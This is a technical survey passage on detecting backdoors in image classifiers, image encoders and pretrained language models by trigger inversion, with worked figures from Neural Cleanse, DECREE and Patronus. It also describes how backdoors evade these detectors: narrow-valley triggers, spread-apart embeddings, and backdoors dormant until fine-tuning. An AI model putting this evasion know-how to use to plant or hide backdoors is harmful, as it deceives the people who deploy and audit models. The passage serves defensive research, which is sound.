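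Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the general idea. The training trigger succeeded on 99.5% of images. Random variants of it succeeded on 75.0%, and variants selected for embeddings close to those of the training trigger succeeded on 93.5%. Variants from outside the permitted family succeeded on only 10.1%, which is about chance. Feng and colleagues don't estimate $L$, so these results support the role of distance between embeddings but don't test the inequality.

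For a given $L$, a larger margin at the training trigger allows more varied triggers to activate the backdoor. Filtering out the one known trigger may then do little to protect the model, but a large margin also makes the backdoor easier for MM-BD to detect.

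## Searching for an unknown trigger, and when the search converges

The smallest shift that moves an embedding into a given class is easy to compute because the boundaries between classes are flat in embedding space, but a defender can't tell from it which pixels cause the shift. Trigger inversion instead uses optimisation to search for a pixel pattern that makes the model assign ordinary inputs to a suspected target class. The boundaries are not flat in input space, so the search can stop at a pattern that is larger than necessary or doesn't work at all.

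### The smallest patch that works

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues describe a trigger by two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ contains a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the pixel that colour replaces:

$$T(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta .$$

For each class $t$, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(f(T(x)),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

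The first term is low when the model assigns the label $t$ to the altered images. The second adds up the entries of the mask, which penalises large patches. During the search, the method adjusts $\lambda$ so that adding the pattern makes the model assign $t$ to more than 99% of the clean images. The defender needs the model's gradients and some correctly labelled images, but no triggered ones.

Geometrically, a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class's region. If the attacker's trigger replaces 16 pixels and works on nearly every image, the smallest mask for the target class can't add up to much more than 16. Other classes have no such shortcut, so their masks must cover enough of the image to outweigh its original content. The size of a class's mask therefore roughly measures how far the other classes lie from its region, in replaced pixels.

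The limit of 16 applies to the best possible mask, and the search may stop at a worse one. Mask size is also a poor guide to faint triggers that cover the whole image. A pattern mixed into a 32 × 32 image at a strength of 10% has a mask size of about 102, even if a person could hardly see it.

To decide whether a mask is suspiciously small, the defender compares it with the median over all classes. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median, and the anomaly index is

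$$\frac{\big|\,\lVert m_k\rVert_1-\text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}} .$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 counts as a target. Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 15, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 82.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the smallest mask has an index of 3.6 and the next smallest has an index of 1.2.

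All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that were not the backdoor's target. A threshold of 2 is loose for that many classes, because if the values were normally distributed, about 29 would fall that far below the average by chance. Even with ten classes, the threshold would flag about a fifth of clean models by chance, and the false alarm rate in the tests of MM-BD was about twice that.

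Large triggers make the target class hard to distinguish by mask size. On traffic sign images 32 pixels wide, when the trigger was a square more than 14 pixels wide, the mask found for the target class was about as large as those for the clean classes. The outlier test also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, although the search still recovered a working trigger for each target. If a trigger works only on certain source classes, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which is much slower.

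### How closely the recovered trigger matches

The recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the attackers' own triggers. The table compares the sizes of the recovered and original triggers. The last column compares how much they raise the average activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the backdoor. It gives the recovered trigger's increase as a share of the original's, calculated from the paper's averages.

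| Model | Original mask size | Recovered mask size | Share of the activation rise reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, BadNets | 16 | 12.0 | 85% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 16 | 14.7 | 87% |
| Faces from YouTube, BadNets | 25 | 22.8 | 84% |
| Faces of public figures, BadNets | 576 | 171 | 68% |
| Faces, Trojan square | 3,481 | 311 | 40% |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 45% |

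For the four BadNets patches, the search found a similar pattern in the same place. For the two Trojan triggers, which the attacker designed to excite particular neurons, it found much smaller patterns in other parts of the image. These patterns also made the model predict the target class, but they had less than half the original triggers' effect on the backdoor neurons.

The difference matters for repair. In the Trojan square model, using the recovered trigger to choose which 30% of neurons to remove cut that trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the original trigger's success rate at 87.3%. Fine-tuning worked better: Wang and colleagues added the recovered trigger to some clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each model for one pass. In all six models, the original triggers then succeeded on at most 6.7% of images.

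Successful repair doesn't prove that the recovered trigger closely matches the original, though. Fine-tuning the two Trojan models on clean images alone reduced attack success to 10.9% and 0%. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that recovered triggers often look little like the originals even when the detector identifies the right class. It also reports that once the defender knows that class, fine-tuning with random images as triggers can bring attack success below 30%.

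Trigger inversion also has a good record outside the original tests. TrojAI, a US research programme, ran repeated contests in detecting backdoored models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, but lists heavy computation and the careful tuning needed for convergence among the method's weaknesses.

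### The effective radius of a trigger

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, offer an explanation for why the search works so often. Most backdoors respond to many variations of their trigger, so the search only has to come close. They measure this tolerance by the trigger's effective radius. For one triggered image $x'$, it is

$$r(x')=\min\big\{\lVert\epsilon\rVert:\ \hat y(x'+\epsilon)\neq\hat y(x')\big\},$$

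where $\epsilon$ may change only the pixels that the trigger covers. The radius for the whole model is the average over many images. It resembles the boundary distance, but it concerns pixels instead of embeddings and allows movement only within the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues trained ten clean and ten backdoored models for each of ten attacks. Neural Cleanse separated the two groups better when the attack's effective radius was larger ($r^2 = 0.60$). With only ten attacks, the true $r^2$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The attacks also differ in other ways, such as the size and visibility of the trigger, so the radius alone may not explain the correlation.

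### A narrow valley in one dimension

Their first theorem concerns a search for a single number between $a$ and $b$. The loss consists of straight pieces, as in a network with ReLU activations, and the trigger lies at the bottom of a valley of width $w$. The steps inside the valley are shorter than its shortest straight piece, so a search that enters never leaves. Let $q$ be the chance that a search outside the valley jumps into it at any one step. After $n$ steps from a random start, the search is in the valley with probability

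$$1-\Big(1-\frac{w}{b-a}\Big)(1-q)^n .$$

The published theorem has $(4-q)^n$ instead of $(1-q)^n$. That must be a mistake, because the result would fall far below zero as $n$ grows, and the version above follows from the paper's argument.

A wider valley raises the probability because more random starts fall inside it. Gradient descent doesn't jump at random, and a search that has settled in a different valley stays there. For such a search, $q$ is zero and only a new start can help. The formula is therefore too optimistic in implying that the search eventually finds any valley, however narrow, if $q$ is above zero. The paper's formula for $q$ is also unreliable, since it can exceed 1 when the steps are small.

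Suppose the pattern is a number $p$ between 0 and 10, and the true trigger is 5. The loss is 0 at the trigger and rises linearly to 1 at a distance $r$ on either side. Beyond that it falls slowly, reaching 0.8 at both ends of the range. If a pattern works when its loss is below 0.5, the effective radius is $r/2$, and the ends of the range are local minima where the pattern doesn't work.

| | Wide valley, $r=2$ | Narrow valley, $r=0.1$ |
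|---|---|---|
| Effective radius | 1 | 0.05 |
| Slope inside the valley | 0.5 | 10 |
| Random starts inside the valley | 40% | 2% |
| Largest step size that never leaves the valley | 4 | 0.01 |
| Random starts needed for a 95% chance of success | 6 | 149 |

Suppose the search starts at $p=6$ and each step is 0.1 times the slope. If the valley is wide, the search moves 0.05 at a time and reaches the trigger after 20 steps. If the valley is narrow, $p=6$ lies outside it, where the loss slopes the other way, so the search drifts to 10.

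With this step size, the search fails even if it starts inside the narrow valley. From $p=5.05$, the first step has a length of 1, so the search jumps over the trigger to 4.05 and then drifts to 0. A step size of 0.005 prevents the jump but makes the search extremely slow outside the valley. A search that starts just outside the valley takes about 24,000 steps to reach the end of the range, where it becomes clear that it has failed.

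The calculation for random starts can't carry over directly to images. A 4 × 4 colour patch has 48 values. If the valley covered 40% of the range of each value, a random start would fall inside it with a probability of about $10^{-19}$, yet Neural Cleanse finds such patches routinely. In real models the loss must slope towards the trigger from much farther away. On a model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues found that the target class's rank by mask size settled after about 12 iterations, which also suggests that the slope starts far from the trigger.

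The example still shows that a search can fail by starting in the wrong place or by stepping too far. A narrow valley makes both failures more likely, so the backdoor is harder to recover. Zhu and colleagues show that a backdoor can have a small effective radius and still work reliably with its exact trigger, so a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee that inversion will succeed.

### Convergence under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

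For searches over many numbers at once, Zhu and colleagues rely on a theorem by Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. A loss $F$ with lowest value $F^\star$ satisfies the condition if there is a number $\mu>0$ such that, at every point $p$,

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla F(p)\rVert^2\ge\mu\,\big(F(p)-F^\star\big).$$

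The gradient can then be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. A loss can meet this condition without being convex, as $p^2+3\sin^2p$ does.

Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A descent step of size $1/L$ then lowers the loss by at least $\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2/(2L)$, which by the condition is at least $\mu/L$ times the remaining excess. Repeating this for $k$ steps gives

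$$F(p_k)-F^\star\le\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^k\big(F(p_0)-F^\star\big).$$

The theorem guarantees that the excess loss falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps if $\mu/L$ is 0.1, and within 459 steps if it is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues use a version that allows an extra penalty, such as one on the size of the mask, and gives the same rate.

They conclude that inversion converges faster for triggers with a large effective radius, because the loss around such triggers has a smaller $L$. The theorem doesn't quite support this, because $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, while the robustness results they cite concern how fast the network's output changes. The convergence rate also depends on $\mu$, which can rise together with $L$. For example, the loss $\tfrac c2p^2$ has a narrower valley when $c$ is larger, but $\mu$ and $L$ both equal $c$, so a single gradient step with step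 size $1/L$ reaches the minimum. A narrow valley slows the search if the defender uses a step size that suits a wide one, or if the valley is much steeper in some directions than in others.

The condition also rules out the main danger, that descent gets stuck at a suboptimal point, because every point with zero gradient is a global minimum wherever the condition holds. The one-dimensional example violates it, since the search can stop at either end with a loss of 0.8. Karimi and colleagues point out that typical deep networks have such suboptimal stopping points. Their remark concerns training a network's weights, but a trigger search passes through the same kind of network and probably has them too. We can therefore use the theorem to estimate how fast the search converges once it is near a trigger, but not to determine whether it will get there.

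### Searching without gradients

A defender who sees only the predicted labels can test random candidates. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how many are enough when any pattern with a high enough success rate will do. Let $\rho$ be the share of candidates that reach the required rate, and suppose that no candidate's rate lies within $\eta$ of it. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, it suffices to test

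$$\frac1\rho\ln\frac2\delta\ \text{ candidates, each on }\ \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4N}{\delta}\ \text{ images},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and both figures round up. If 2% of candidates work, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, this means 185 candidates on 481 images each, or about 89,000 queries. Halving the share that work roughly doubles the cost.

A defender can do better by choosing each query based on earlier answers, but success rates don't determine how much better. Hwang and Seok construct two families of 24 possible models each. The models have the same success rates in both families, and each query returns every label equally often when averaged over the models. Yet the best strategy needs 4 queries in one family and 7 in the other. With 1,536 possible models, it would need 10 and 511.

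The difference comes from the labels that failed candidates receive. In the first family, each label eliminates half of the remaining models, while in the second it may eliminate only one. If the defender learns only whether a candidate reached the target class, the search takes 23 queries in both families of 24 models. These constructions unrealistically assume that the defender knows the full list of possible models, but they show that failed triggers can provide useful information.

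### Image encoders without class labels

Neural Cleanse needs a list of classes to search, but a pretrained image encoder outputs only embeddings, and its users add their own classes later. Testing a classifier built on the encoder can miss the backdoor if none of its classes match the backdoor's target. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse gave a house-number classifier built on the encoder an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold for flagging a backdoor. Classifiers of everyday objects and traffic signs, which had no class for that digit, scored 1.23 and 1.49, both below the threshold.

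Their own method, DECREE, searches for a small patch that makes the embeddings of different images alike. With $\varphi$ for the encoder and the same mask and pattern as before, it solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(\varphi(T(x_i)),\,\varphi(T(x_j))\big)>0.99 .$$

(The paper defines the mask the other way round, as the share of each pixel that remains.) For embeddings of length one, the average cosine equals one minus the mean squared distance from the centroid, so a value of 0.99 means a typical distance of 0.1. Attackers seek the same kind of compactness when they optimise a trigger.

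In a clean encoder, the embeddings of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. Any encoder will give similar embeddings if a patch covers most of the picture, so DECREE checks the patch's size and flags an encoder if the mask is less than 10% of its largest possible size.

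Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders. It caught 330 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Each encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions for the digit one. Several captions give several target points, which makes the triggered embeddings less compact. DECREE also worked with images from a different dataset than the encoder's training data.

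These results mostly concern patches. DECREE can fail on triggers that cover the whole image and on attacks with weaker effects, and it missed most of the models attacked with BadCLIP++. An attacker also escaped detection, with a mask size of 14%, by training the encoder to keep triggered embeddings apart. However, attack success on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. *InverTune* (2025) reports that a related search in CLIP's embedding space usually converges within a few hundred iterations.

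### Pretrained language models

The search is harder in text because words are discrete. A gradient gives a direction in which to change a word's vector, but the new vector may not match any word. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several inversion methods recovered a one-token trigger in only some settings, and that the best method's lead was particularly large for a three-token trigger.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors planted in a language model before its users fine-tune it for their own tasks. The attacker ties each trigger to a chosen embedding, without knowing what classes the users will need. The table gives average cosine similarities for the language model BERT.

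| Texts compared | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean with clean | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Triggered with triggered | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Clean with triggered | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Adding the trigger to a text hardly changes its embedding in the clean model. In the backdoored model, the new embedding is almost at right angles to the original, texts with the same trigger cluster tightly together, and different triggers produce separate clusters. Patronus searches for words with all three effects.

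The search starts with several random words, eight by default, and inserts each into a set of clean texts. Texts with the same inserted word form a group, and the unaltered texts form another. For an embedding $z_i$ of length one and another member $z_p$ of its group, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

averaged over the group, with a constant $\tau$. It is low when embeddings are close to their own group and far from the others. To improve a candidate word with vector $e_t$, Patronus estimates the effect of replacing it by each word $w$ in the vocabulary as $(e_w-e_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}L$, where $L$ is the total loss. This is a linear approximation, so a promising replacement may turn out worse than estimated. Patronus therefore keeps several combinations of words under consideration, a technique known as beam search.

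For triggers that the model splits into several tokens, the search chooses from a dictionary of 7,000 whole words, which prevents meaningless combinations of fragments. Patronus then checks each candidate by adding it to clean texts. A real trigger should move the texts' embeddings far from their original positions and close to one another. Further rounds exclude the triggers already found.

Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in 436 models from eight families, and Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of them. These figures cover only backdoored models, so they don't give a false alarm rate. In models with six triggers each, five rounds of Patronus recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, depending on the attack. LMSanitator, an earlier method that searches among output embeddings instead of words, recovered 90% to 93% of the single-token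 triggers and 61% to 76% of the whole-word triggers with 100 rounds, and took longer.

Fine-tuning with the recovered triggers and correct labels reduced the success of one attack on a film-review task from 100% to 7.7%, close to the 8.0% error rate of a clean model. Zhao and colleagues argue that the repair also disables triggers the search missed, because all triggers lead to a shared region of embeddings. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that different triggers form separate clusters, so the claim should be tested on missed triggers before defenders rely on it.

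### What a recovered pattern establishes

A successful search finds a pattern that works, and a much smaller pattern than usual is evidence of a backdoor. But the search doesn't identify the attacker's trigger, because different patterns can reach the same region of embeddings, as Abad and colleagues argue. Removing neurons based on the recovered pattern can therefore fail to disable the original trigger, as happened with the Trojan models.

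A model may also have more than one trigger. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions for the same traffic-sign class, and a single search found only one of them. Three rounds of searching and fine-tuning reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. But a defender who doesn't know how many triggers there are has no clear stopping point, because a failed search can mean either that no triggers remain or that the remaining ones have narrow valleys.

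The timing of the search also matters. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor can lie dormant in a pretrained encoder and appear only after users fine-tune it on clean data, so a search of the original encoder may find nothing.
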